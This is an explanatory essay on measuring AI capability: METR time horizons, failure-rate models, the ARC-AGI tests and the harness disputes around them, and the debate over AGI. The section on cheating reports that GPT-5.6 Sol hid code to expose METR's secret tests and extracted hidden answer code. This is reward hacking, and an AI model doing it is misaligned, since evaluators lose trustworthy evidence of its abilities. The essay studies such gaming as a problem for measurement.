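The growth has sped up since the original study. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, for 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. On the larger suite, METR found doubling times of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The doubling time of 3.6 months reported in November, about 110 days, is longer than 89 days, but the tasks and models are different, so the difference isn't good evidence of a slowdown.

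Horizons that double every seven months grow by a factor of 3.3 in a year, while horizons that double every 3.6 months grow by a factor of ten.

Ngo guessed in 2023 that t would grow tenfold every 18 months, or double every 5.4 months. Time horizons have recently grown faster than that, and Kokotajlo predicted this acceleration. At the end of 2025, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 19,000 seconds on software tasks, while Kokotajlo had guessed 100 seconds for that year. But his numbers were for systems that can do nearly all relevant intellectual tasks of a given length. The gap doesn't show that he was too cautious, because most of it could come from the choice of tasks and the 50% standard.

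Even people who follow these measurements closely have underestimated the growth. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. By March, Cotra, who had since joined METR, thought the forecast was "much too conservative". The horizon reported in November was a work week, or about 40 hours.

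In the original study, Kwa and colleagues also estimated when AI would reach a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, and their central estimate was mid-2029. They chose a month partly because Ngo had written that a 1-month AGI would be able to write large programs and make scientific discoveries, and partly because a new employee often starts to be useful after about that long. Getting from 40 hours to 167 takes two doublings, or a little over seven months at the current rate, so AI would reach a one-month horizon on software tasks in 2027.

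## Does the time people need predict what AI finds hard?

On METR's software tasks, the time people need predicts an AI's success well. Models that nearly always complete one-minute tasks fail more often on one-hour tasks and more often still on ten-hour ones. This supports the claim that longer tasks are harder for AI, but the time people need predicts success much less well when tasks are similar in length or come from different kinds of work.

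On most tasks near its time horizon, GPT-5 either succeeded every time or failed every time. The statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian found the same pattern in the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. If attempts were independent and the chance of success depended only on the AI and the task's length, all of an AI's attempts at a task would have the same result about 60% of the time. The actual figure was 83%. Usually an AI either can do a given task or can't, and the task's length only roughly predicts which.

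### Where longer tasks are hardly harder

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this with item-response theory, a method that exam designers use to estimate how hard each question is and how able each student is from the same set of answers. Here the AIs are the students and the tasks are the questions. The probability that an AI succeeds is roughly

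p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b × d)))

where a is the AI's ability, d is the task's difficulty and b is the same for every AI. An AI has a 50% chance on a task when a equals b × d.

They then related difficulty to human time with a spline, a smooth curve made of several joined pieces. It could be steep in one range and flat in another, and their only restriction was that it could never fall. Their model also allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty.

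Difficulty for AI rose steadily with each doubling of human time over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An AI with a 15-minute horizon is only slightly better than one with a 4-minute horizon at tasks of any length.

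The flat stretch matters when people infer steady AI progress from a horizon that keeps doubling. Going from 2 to 30 minutes takes almost four doublings but represents little progress. The models most affected have horizons of 2 to 15 minutes and are mostly from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the new curves nearly match the old ones, so the flat stretch does not explain the rapid growth of the past two years.

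To check that the spline was not just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 families of similar tasks into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. The spline predicted better than a straight line on all 12 accuracy measures. For most individual AIs, the improvement was too small to be certain, so the evidence comes from all 26 AIs together.

They also found that their ability scores, when put on the scale of METR's chart, matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. The chart therefore seems to reflect the models' ability well, even where its figures in minutes are inaccurate.

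None of the 228 tasks takes a person more than about 30 hours. Difficulty could level off again or rise more steeply for longer tasks, and nobody can tell which from these 228. A forecast of when AI will do month-long tasks depends on which of the two happens.

### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple reason why success falls with length. He suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human time. If h is the agent's 50% horizon, its probability of completing a task with human time t is

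p = 2^(−t/h)

Radioactive decay follows the same formula, with h as the half-life. An agent with a 10-hour horizon has a 93% chance of completing each hour of work, so it completes all ten hours about half the time (0.93^10 ≈ 0.5). Ord thought that long tasks might consist of many steps that the agent has to get right, and that agents might be bad at recovering from mistakes. This would explain why an AI that completes a day's work half the time would complete a two-day task only a quarter of the time, since it has to succeed on both days.

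Under this model, the horizon for any success rate p is h × log₂(1/p), where h is the 50% horizon. If h is 10 hours, the 80% horizon is about 3.2 hours and the 99% horizon is about 9 minutes. Ord calculated that if horizons doubled every seven months, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did. If they double every 3.6 months, the delay is about 22 months.

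The data fit this model only roughly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter instead of the predicted third or so. Ord considered this difference within the margin of error. But the 80% horizons in METR's original study were generally between a sixth and a quarter as long as the 50% horizons, so the deviations were all in the same direction.

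The people METR timed deviated even more from a constant failure rate. They succeeded on about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant failure rate predicts about 6% success at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. This could be because people are better at correcting mistakes. It could also be because the results combine people of different ability, so the weaker ones fail early and the stronger ones account for most of the successes on long tasks.

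In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a more flexible formula:

p = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, at around 0.6 for AI agents, compared with 0.37 for people. Newer models failed less often at every stage, but their k had hardly changed. If a person and an AI both had a 10-hour horizon, the person would complete 31% of 40-hour tasks and the AI 20%, but the AI would complete 84% of one-hour tasks and the person 74%.

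For an agent with a 10-hour horizon, the three formulas give these results:

| | METR's logistic curve (b = 0.6) | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 1-hour tasks | 88% | 93% | 84% |
| Success on 5-hour tasks | 65% | 71% | 63% |
| Success on 20-hour tasks | 35% | 25% | 35% |
| Success on 40-hour tasks | 23% | 6% | 20% |
| 80% horizon | 2 hours | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours |
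| 99% horizon | 3 minutes | 9 minutes | 31 seconds |

A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce a falling failure rate even if the rate is constant on each task, as Ord had already pointed out. The fall therefore does not prove that agents get better at a task as they go along. GPT-5's results support Ord's explanation. If it had an independent 50% chance of success on each rollout near its horizon, six rollouts of a task would all have the same result only about 3% of the time. It got the same result all six times on about two thirds of those tasks, so most of its failures were not random slips.

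The choice between the logistic curve and the falling rate matters most for work that has to be reliable. Ord estimates that the falling rate gives a 99% horizon a twentieth as long as METR's logistic curve does. The two fit the data about equally well, as METR also found when it tested both on tasks it had left out of the fit.

Even 80% horizons are disputed. When METR tried other reasonable curves, the 80% horizons of recent models rose by up to 100%. But Jonas Moss argues in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* that the published 80% figures are about ten times too high, because METR does not model how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty.

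In a January post on the limits of its method, METR (2026) wrote that measuring 99% horizons would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of errors, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero. METR also noted that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, so a company can't give a model every task shorter than its 50% horizon.

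### Different kinds of work

A model's time horizon can be 100 times shorter for one kind of work than for another. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method beyond software and reported that horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models were poor at interpreting images. It put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at about two minutes for making coffee in the real world, compared with about two hours for software.

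Judging difficulty by the time people need would have wrongly predicted that AI would find simple computer tasks easier than searching long texts. On OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks, people completed about 73% of the tasks, with a median time of 112 seconds. Epoch AI reported that the best AI systems at the time completed a little over 40%, although they could already find information in texts that would take most people days to read.

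In some kinds of work, tasks that take people longer are not reliably harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR found only a weak correlation between human time and AI success on questions about videos, and doubted whether a time horizon made sense there. They also cite a 2026 study by Matthias Mertens and colleagues, which found that human time was a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of tasks from the labor market.

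Software has exceptions too. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark consists of freelance programming jobs with the prices clients paid. A job's price should roughly reflect the hours it takes, but price did not correlate with whether a model could do the job. One of the original study's main authors wrote in METR's post that he still did not know why.

METR replies that horizons grew exponentially in the other domains too. If so, the method can still track progress within one kind of work, as long as the time people need predicts whether AI succeeds at it.

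### Which tasks happen to be in the suite

The subject of a task can matter more than its length. In December 2025, the blogger shash42 argued in *How to game the METR plot* that a company could lengthen its model's horizon by training it on cybersecurity contests. METR's suite then had only 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range that mattered most for the leading models, and many of them came from such contests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed all six tasks between two and four hours. The blogger suspected this was because most of them were about cybersecurity, where AI companies were cautious about training their models.

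A check by METR shows how much a few tasks can affect a model's horizon. When METR left out the tasks that anyone can read online, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. The horizons of most other models changed by only 5% to 10%. The difference came mainly from four machine-learning research problems. Opus 4.5 had success rates of 0% to 50% on these problems, and Opus 4.6 had success rates of 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. Opus 4.6 seems especially good at making programs score higher or run faster, so METR thinks the improvement is probably real. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in its horizons, ahead of the choice of curve.

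The suite also leans toward things that AI is about to learn, because METR mostly writes tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within one or two years. A program can score these tasks, so AI companies can use similar ones for reinforcement learning. Progress on the suite could therefore be faster than on work that is harder to score.

### Messy work and unfamiliar code

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and everything needed to finish them. Most jobs are messier, because the goal is vague, other people are involved and no program can score the result. METR reports that agents did worse on the messier tasks in the original study, and that their performance dropped substantially in a later study when evaluators judged the work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic score.

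None of the tasks involves going back and forth with a person, which METR admits makes very long horizons hard to interpret. An AI with a three-year horizon might be able to replace an employee whose manager gives regular feedback, or it might be able to do the whole project alone, and the suite provides no way to tell which.

How long a task takes people also depends on who does it. METR's staff were 5 to 18 times faster than contractors on code that the staff maintained. If that ratio held generally, a 10-hour horizon would correspond to between 33 minutes and 2 hours of an experienced employee's work. The comparison covers only a few problems, but it shows that a task has no single human time.

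People also work at different speeds. METR estimates that 80% of single timed attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, so two tasks with recorded times of one and two hours could easily be equally long. Averaging several attempts reduces this error, but 29% of the tasks have no usable measured time, and times are most often missing for the longest tasks.

### How cheating changes the result

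Cheating can make a measured horizon almost meaningless. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported three very different horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, all based on the same rollouts:

| How METR treated cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

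The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, which equals about 16 months of progress at a doubling time of 3.6 months.

METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests METR would use for scoring. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model tested with the same harness.

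Human time measures the difficulty of solving a task as intended. If a model can find the answer in a hidden file, a task that takes a person 20 hours may take only a few minutes. Counting this as a success overstates what the model can do, but counting it as a failure may understate it, since the model might have solved the task as intended if it had found no shortcut. Leaving out such attempts avoids both problems, but it left METR with no data for several long tasks.

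METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared. It also noted that the wording of a task and the harness's instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the test may be part of the problem.

### What METR still defends

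METR trusts the long-run growth of horizons more than the figure for any one model. Its longest tasks take about 10,000 times as long as its shortest, so the trend would be almost the same whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. The horizon doubled almost 15 times between GPT-2, at two seconds, and Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours. If one of those horizons were wrong by a factor of four, the number of doublings would change by two and the average doubling time by roughly 15%.

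Recent growth is less certain, because it covers fewer doublings and depends on the tasks whose human times are least reliable. Horizons doubled about three times between late 2025 and November 2026, from about 5 hours to about 40, so a factor-of-two error at one end would change the count by a third. METR's post acknowledges the problem. Tom Cunningham, also at METR, had pointed out that if METR consistently overestimates or underestimates how long its longest tasks take people, it could be wrong about how much progress sped up in 2025.

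## How can general reasoning be tested?

A model with a long time horizon on software tasks could still lack abilities that most people have. Some researchers therefore test many abilities and add up the scores. Others give a system something it has never seen and measure how efficiently it learns.

### Adding up ten abilities

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tested breadth in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. For the range, they relied on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists arrived at this theory by giving many tests to many people, looking for scores that rise and fall together, and treating each cluster as one ability. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted it into ten abilities worth 10 points each:

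| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to learn from experience and keep what was learned. Unless other software saves a conversation, nothing from it carries over to the next.

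The total can hide such a gap. A system with full marks for everything except storing memories would score 90, even though it would be like an employee who forgets every evening what they learned that day. If the ten scores were multiplied instead of added, both models would get zero. The psychological theory doesn't establish which calculation is right, or why speed should count as much as reasoning.

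Developers can also make up for a weakness without removing it. A model that cannot form lasting memories can reread a long record of past events before each answer. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that this can look like general ability. Rereading works for a day's notes but becomes slow and expensive for a year's.

A more basic problem is that the ten clusters describe human abilities, while an AI's abilities can be uneven even within one cluster. For example, GPT-6 Astra reads text in images as well as people do but is far worse than they are at recognizing things, although both count as vision. Tests designed for people can therefore miss weaknesses that people almost never have.

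### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, objected to measuring intelligence by skill at all. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that developers can buy almost any level of skill at a known task with enough training data or enough hand-written rules. A chess program's rating mostly shows how well its makers prepared it for chess. Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, his formula is an average over many tasks of

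(skill reached × difficulty of generalizing) / (prior knowledge + experience)

Prior knowledge is what the system has before it starts a task, and experience is what it takes in while learning. Generalizing is harder when the final test differs more from that experience. If two systems start with the same knowledge and end up equally good at a game, but one needed 10 practice rounds and the other 10 million, the first is more intelligent by this definition. The full formula measures these quantities by the lengths of the shortest possible computer programs, which nobody can calculate in general. The formula has guided the design of tests, but nobody has used it to score a real system.

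Chollet's own test was a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and in every pair the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Here is one pair from a public puzzle, with G for green, Y for yellow and dots for black cells:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| · · · · · · | · · · · · · |
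| · · G · · · | · · G · · · |
| · G · G · · | · G Y G · · |
| · · G · G · | · · G Y G · |
| · · · G · · | · · · G · · |
| · · · · · · | · · · · · · |

The rule is to turn every black cell yellow if green cells enclose it. Green cells that touch only at their corners still form a closed wall. Solving the puzzle requires understanding inside and outside, but no language or facts about the world. Chollet limited all the puzzles to "core knowledge" of this kind, which people have from early childhood, so that solvers would start roughly equal. The small number of examples also keeps their experience equal.

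### How AI caught up on the grid puzzles

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that people take about 30 seconds to solve an average ARC-AGI-1 puzzle. They take about 300 seconds on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set in the same format from March 2025. Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop founded the ARC Prize Foundation to maintain the puzzles and run a yearly contest.

The foundation reports that language models without thinking still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. A few months earlier, Greenblatt had found that a model could immediately solve math problems that take people minutes. Unfamiliar puzzles that take people 30 seconds were therefore harder for such models than familiar problems that take people several minutes.

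Training models to think at length greatly improved their scores on the ARC-AGI tests. OpenAI's o3, an early model of this kind, scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024 and 87.5% with more computing power, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). ARC Prize's *Results* shows that by November 2026 the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all reached 98.5% on the same test. GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

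Progress was just as fast in the contest, where entries run on limited hardware without internet access and so cannot call the leading commercial models. According to the organizers' *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the best entry of 2025 solved 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for 20 cents each. On December 4, 2026, ARC Prize announced that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, had won the 2026 contest with 91.25%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85%.

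*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes how one of the top entries worked. Several agents independently wrote programs to transform the grids and tested them on the examples, then another agent reviewed their answers. Frieder compressed an open model with 176 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) until it ran on four modest graphics chips. The system scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard. Frieder attributes the result to many small choices in design and training, none decisive on its own.

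A model trained from scratch with 76 million parameters, less than a two-thousandth as many as Frieder's, scored 35.69% on the same leaderboard. A model that small has nothing like general intelligence, so at least a third of the puzzles must be solvable without it.

### Had the models practiced?

Each ARC puzzle is unique, and the test puzzles are secret, so a model can't memorize the answers. But a company can have a model invent and solve millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically, and train the model on the successful ones. The secret puzzles are then no longer very new to the model. The ARC Prize Foundation believes something like this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not the companies intended it.

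Its evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the grids as numbers, with no mention of ARC or of colors, but in its thinking it wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colors that ARC assigns to those numbers. Its training data had clearly included material about ARC, though public discussions alone could have taught it the colors, and the test doesn't show how much the training helped. Still, a score of 95% on puzzles in a familiar format is weaker evidence of learning than the same score would have been in 2019.

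### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors and can use up to five keys, an undo button and, in some games, a click on any cell. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help. The instructions to a model begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." and otherwise cover only how to reply. The player has to find out what the keys do, what the objects are and what counts as winning.

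In the public game ls20, the player steers a block through a maze. One pattern appears in a corner of the screen and another at the exit. Moving over certain marked cells changes the pattern in the corner, for instance by rotating it, and the exit opens only when the two match. Every move uses up part of a bar, and the player has three lives. A person usually notices after a few moves that the block follows the arrow keys, then that something changes in the corner, and only later works out how the change relates to the exit.

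The first level of each game is easy enough to serve as a tutorial. Pressing keys at random wins the first level of the game ls20 about once in 355 attempts. For later levels, the designers wanted random play to win less than once in 10,000 attempts. These levels require players to combine what they learned earlier, so a player who passed the first level by luck will soon get stuck.

The designers also tried to make practice less useful. Only 25 games are public, and these are easier than the 110 private ones and have little in common with them. To check that two games differed, they tested whether both could be solved by a single program less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. If so, the games were too similar.

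### Counting moves against people

A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people who are also playing for the first time. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model takes a, its score for that level is (h/a)², up to a maximum of 115%. ARC Prize gives this example in its documentation for a level with a human baseline of 10 actions:

| Actions the model takes | Level score |
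|---|---|
| 10 | 100% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 1% |

Squaring makes trial and error expensive. A model that tries everything may eventually win, but it gets almost no credit.

Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more. Suppose a game has five levels with a baseline of 10 actions each. A model finishes the first two in 10 actions each and the next two in 20 each, then fails the last. Its game score is (1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0) / 15, or about 32%. Even with perfect play on the first four levels, it would have scored at most 10/15, or about 67%. The final result is the average of all the game scores.

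The human baseline comes from 486 members of the public, whom ARC Prize tested at a center in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game. For each level, ARC Prize uses the median number of actions among those who finished it, or the higher of the two middle values if an even number of people finished.

This baseline is higher than it sounds because it leaves out everyone who failed the level. ARC Prize describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, which means only that at least two people solved each one. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that all ten players finished one public game, while only 2 of 14 finished another. Across the 25 public games, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. OpenAI estimates from the same records that the average tester would score 48%. A model that scores 100% is therefore much better at these games than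 the average tester.

For unfamiliar games in early 2026, the time people needed was a very poor guide to how hard they would be for AI. A successful human attempt took a median of 8.1 minutes, far less than people need for the longest of METR's tasks. Leading models were already completing those tasks when they scored below 1% on the games.

### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% in September, depending on the harness. ARC Prize now uses two:

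- The standard harness gives every model the same simple interface. A model can carry forward notes in its replies, but it loses its private thinking after each action.
- The provider adapter uses memory features that the model's own developer offers. It keeps the thinking from one action to the next and summarizes the history when it gets too long.

The following scores are for the 55 private games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models. The standard-harness scores since October come from Faisal, and the rest come from ARC Prize.

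| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | — |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | — |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Greg Kamradt reported in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. He noticed that it wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking objects and planning moves. This looks more like learning a game than searching through possible moves. The winning program in a 2025 preview contest, by contrast, scored 12.58% mostly by predicting which actions would change the screen and trying as many as it could.

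Contest entries have also improved, though they still score lower than the commercial models. Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, and nobody has yet won the $700,000 grand prize for a score of 100%.

### Which harness is fair?

The same model scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in the other. OpenAI and ARC Prize had been arguing about this since July, when OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol could barely play simple games even though it had solved open problems in mathematics.

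In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders explained the low score. The official harness discarded the model's private thinking after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from a record of its moves and some short notes. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record once the text exceeded 175,000 characters. One screen has 4,096 cells, so the limit allows about 42 screens even at one character per cell. A single level can take people 50 actions, so the model could lose the start of a level before reaching the end.

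Bigio and Sanders turned on two settings, one that keeps the model's thinking and one that summarizes old text instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. They argued that this is the fair way to test the model because OpenAI trains its models to work with these settings and uses them in its products.

ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings so that it can compare models fairly, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. It also distrusted harnesses because of an experiment before the launch, in which it paid researchers to build some using three of the public games and then tested them on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another,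 called bp35. People also found bp35 hard to finish, but at least ten of the 14 who tried it completed six or more of its nine levels. The researchers had built their own understanding of some games into the harness, and that understanding didn't carry over to a different game. The ARC Prize Foundation argued that a real AGI would need no such help.

That argument is convincing for harnesses built around ARC-AGI-3, but it does not apply to OpenAI's two settings. Keeping a model's thinking lets it remember its earlier reasoning, as every human player can, without giving it any information about mazes or patterns. The adapter score is the better measure of whether an AI system can learn an unfamiliar game.

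The standard score measures something narrower, which is how well a model performs when it has to put everything important in its notes. It is also less neutral than it appears, because a model trained to rely on its earlier thinking loses more when the harness deletes that thinking. Claude Fable 5.2 scores higher than GPT-6.2 Astra in the standard harness and lower with the adapter, and neither ranking reflects only the models' ability to learn.

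In September ARC Prize settled on reporting both scores. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that many reports nevertheless compared GPT-6 Astra's score with the adapter (99.9%) to GPT-5.6 Sol's score without it (7.8%). That comparison is unfair, but the title overstates the harness's role, because most of the improvement came from the model. In the standard harness, scores rose from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7% in two months, and the settings that took Astra to 99.9% had taken Sol only to 38.3%, on easier games.

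Constantin also reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points higher than its score at maximum effort in the standard harness. For this model, memory of what had happened improved the score more than extra reasoning about each move. Reasoning helped more when memory was poor. In the standard harness, raising the effort from medium to maximum increased the score from 38.6% to 62.7% and cut the total cost from about $48,000 to $26,000 because the model wasted fewer moves.

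The harness may also help models perceive the game. People see a colored picture, but a model receives thousands of numbers as text. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) claims in its title that perception, not planning, "governs" ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize rejects this, citing the Duke harness, with which a model could win a game using the same text format. That isn't conclusive, because the Duke harness lets the model write code to extract information from past screens, and this code can handle part of the perception. A low score in the standard harness could therefore come from poor perception, poor memory or poor reasoning, and the score alone doesn't show which.

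### What a perfect score leaves out

ARC-AGI-3 counts only the actions a model takes in a game, not how much it thinks. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. The people in San Francisco received about $130 per session, plus $5 for each game they solved. They typically got through nine games in a session, so they received at most about $20 per game. Costs of this kind usually fall quickly, and Chollet's definition doesn't count them.

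The larger omission is prior knowledge, which the definition counts. A model has learned from more text than a person could read in many lifetimes, and much of it describes games, puzzles and programs. ARC-AGI-3 avoids letters, numbers and familiar pictures, but it can't remove what a model already knows about keys, exits and lives. Under Chollet's formula, all this knowledge could make a model count as much less intelligent than a person with the same score. But evolution also gave humans a great deal of prior knowledge, and nobody knows how to measure either amount.

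Companies can also train models on games they make themselves. ARC Prize foresaw this and made the private games different from the public ones, but once a format is public, developers can train on more and more of the kinds of games it allows. An outsider can't easily tell whether a model has learned to explore unfamiliar worlds in general or only worlds like the ones in these games.

ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and does not regard the 100% score as proof of it. When it published its data on human players, it wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." The gap documented in that data has since closed. ARC Prize is now working on ARC-AGI-4, due in early 2027, which will test whether AI can come up with new ideas. The foundation has always described the series as a search for remaining gaps, though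 critics could call the new test moving the goalposts. Such a test can show that something is missing, but passing it rules out only that particular gap.

### The exchange in Nature

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in Nature in early 2026 that AI already has human-level intelligence and that "the evidence is clear". They point out that people are neither perfect nor good at everything, and conclude that a machine doesn't have to be either to be intelligent. Their evidence includes success in the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

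In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in Nature, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse the other side of changing the definition of AGI. They say the term originally meant flexible, robust competence in a wide range of environments, and cite Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who in 2007 defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across many environments. Tests usually measure one narrow skill at a time, and developers can train for them. The Turing test is especially easy to pass by fooling people, as the chatbot Eugene Goostman did by exploiting superficial cues in conversation.

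Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argue that the right behavior can have the wrong cause. In 1964, psychologists trained pigeons to pick out photographs that had people in them. The pigeons could then sort pictures they had never seen, but nobody concluded that they could reason abstractly. Quattrociocchi and colleagues see something similar in a study where language models often gave news sources the same reliability ratings as people did but used different criteria. The models tended to answer confidently even when there was little evidence, while people tended to withhold judgment.

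The pigeons are a good reason to distrust a single test, but they don't show that behavior is irrelevant, because a pigeon's behavior on other tasks reveals its limits. The three authors' own criteria, such as generalizing to new situations and avoiding systematic failures, also describe what a system does, so better tests could in principle settle whether a system meets them.

Later results in 2026 have undercut several of their factual claims. They wrote that language models struggle with long-horizon reasoning, but models can now finish software tasks that take a person a work week. They dismissed AI's solutions to open mathematical problems as mostly a fast search through existing techniques, and called some of those problems obscure, but the Riemann hypothesis is not obscure. They also called systems brittle outside familiar tests, but models have since learned more than 50 unfamiliar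 games more efficiently than the typical successful human player.

Other parts of the critics' reply still hold. Alpöge guided Claude for months, which fits their claim that AI depends on people to set tasks and correct mistakes. They also list reliability as a requirement, and even the best model in Humanity's First Exam got about 11 easy questions wrong almost every time. Whether such failures rule out general intelligence depends on the definition. Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks would compare them with the blind spots every person has, while the critics want a system people can depend on in situations it wasn't prepared for.

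ARC-AGI-3 is a useful but narrow sample of environments by Legg and Hutter's standard. Every game takes place on the same small grid, nothing happens until the player moves, and a person can finish most of the games in a few minutes. A model that remembers its thinking for the length of a game can do very well without being able to store what it learns permanently, an ability on which GPT-5 scored zero. A new employee has to keep learning and remembering new things over months, often while working out what the job is.

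## How does AI do at open-ended work that needs judgment?

AI does much worse at open-ended work than one would expect from its results on checkable tasks, though it is improving. Leading models can finish software tasks that take a person a work week. But when Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, tried six models on its own work in November 2026, none met its standard for employees.

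Work is open-ended when it has no single right result, such as planning a research project, designing a chart or deciding whether an argument is good.

### Why this work is hard to test

A research plan can't be checked against an answer key. Two good plans may have nothing in common, and a bad plan can look much like a good one until somebody carries it out. A team that runs six-month projects one after another learns how only two of its plans turned out each year.

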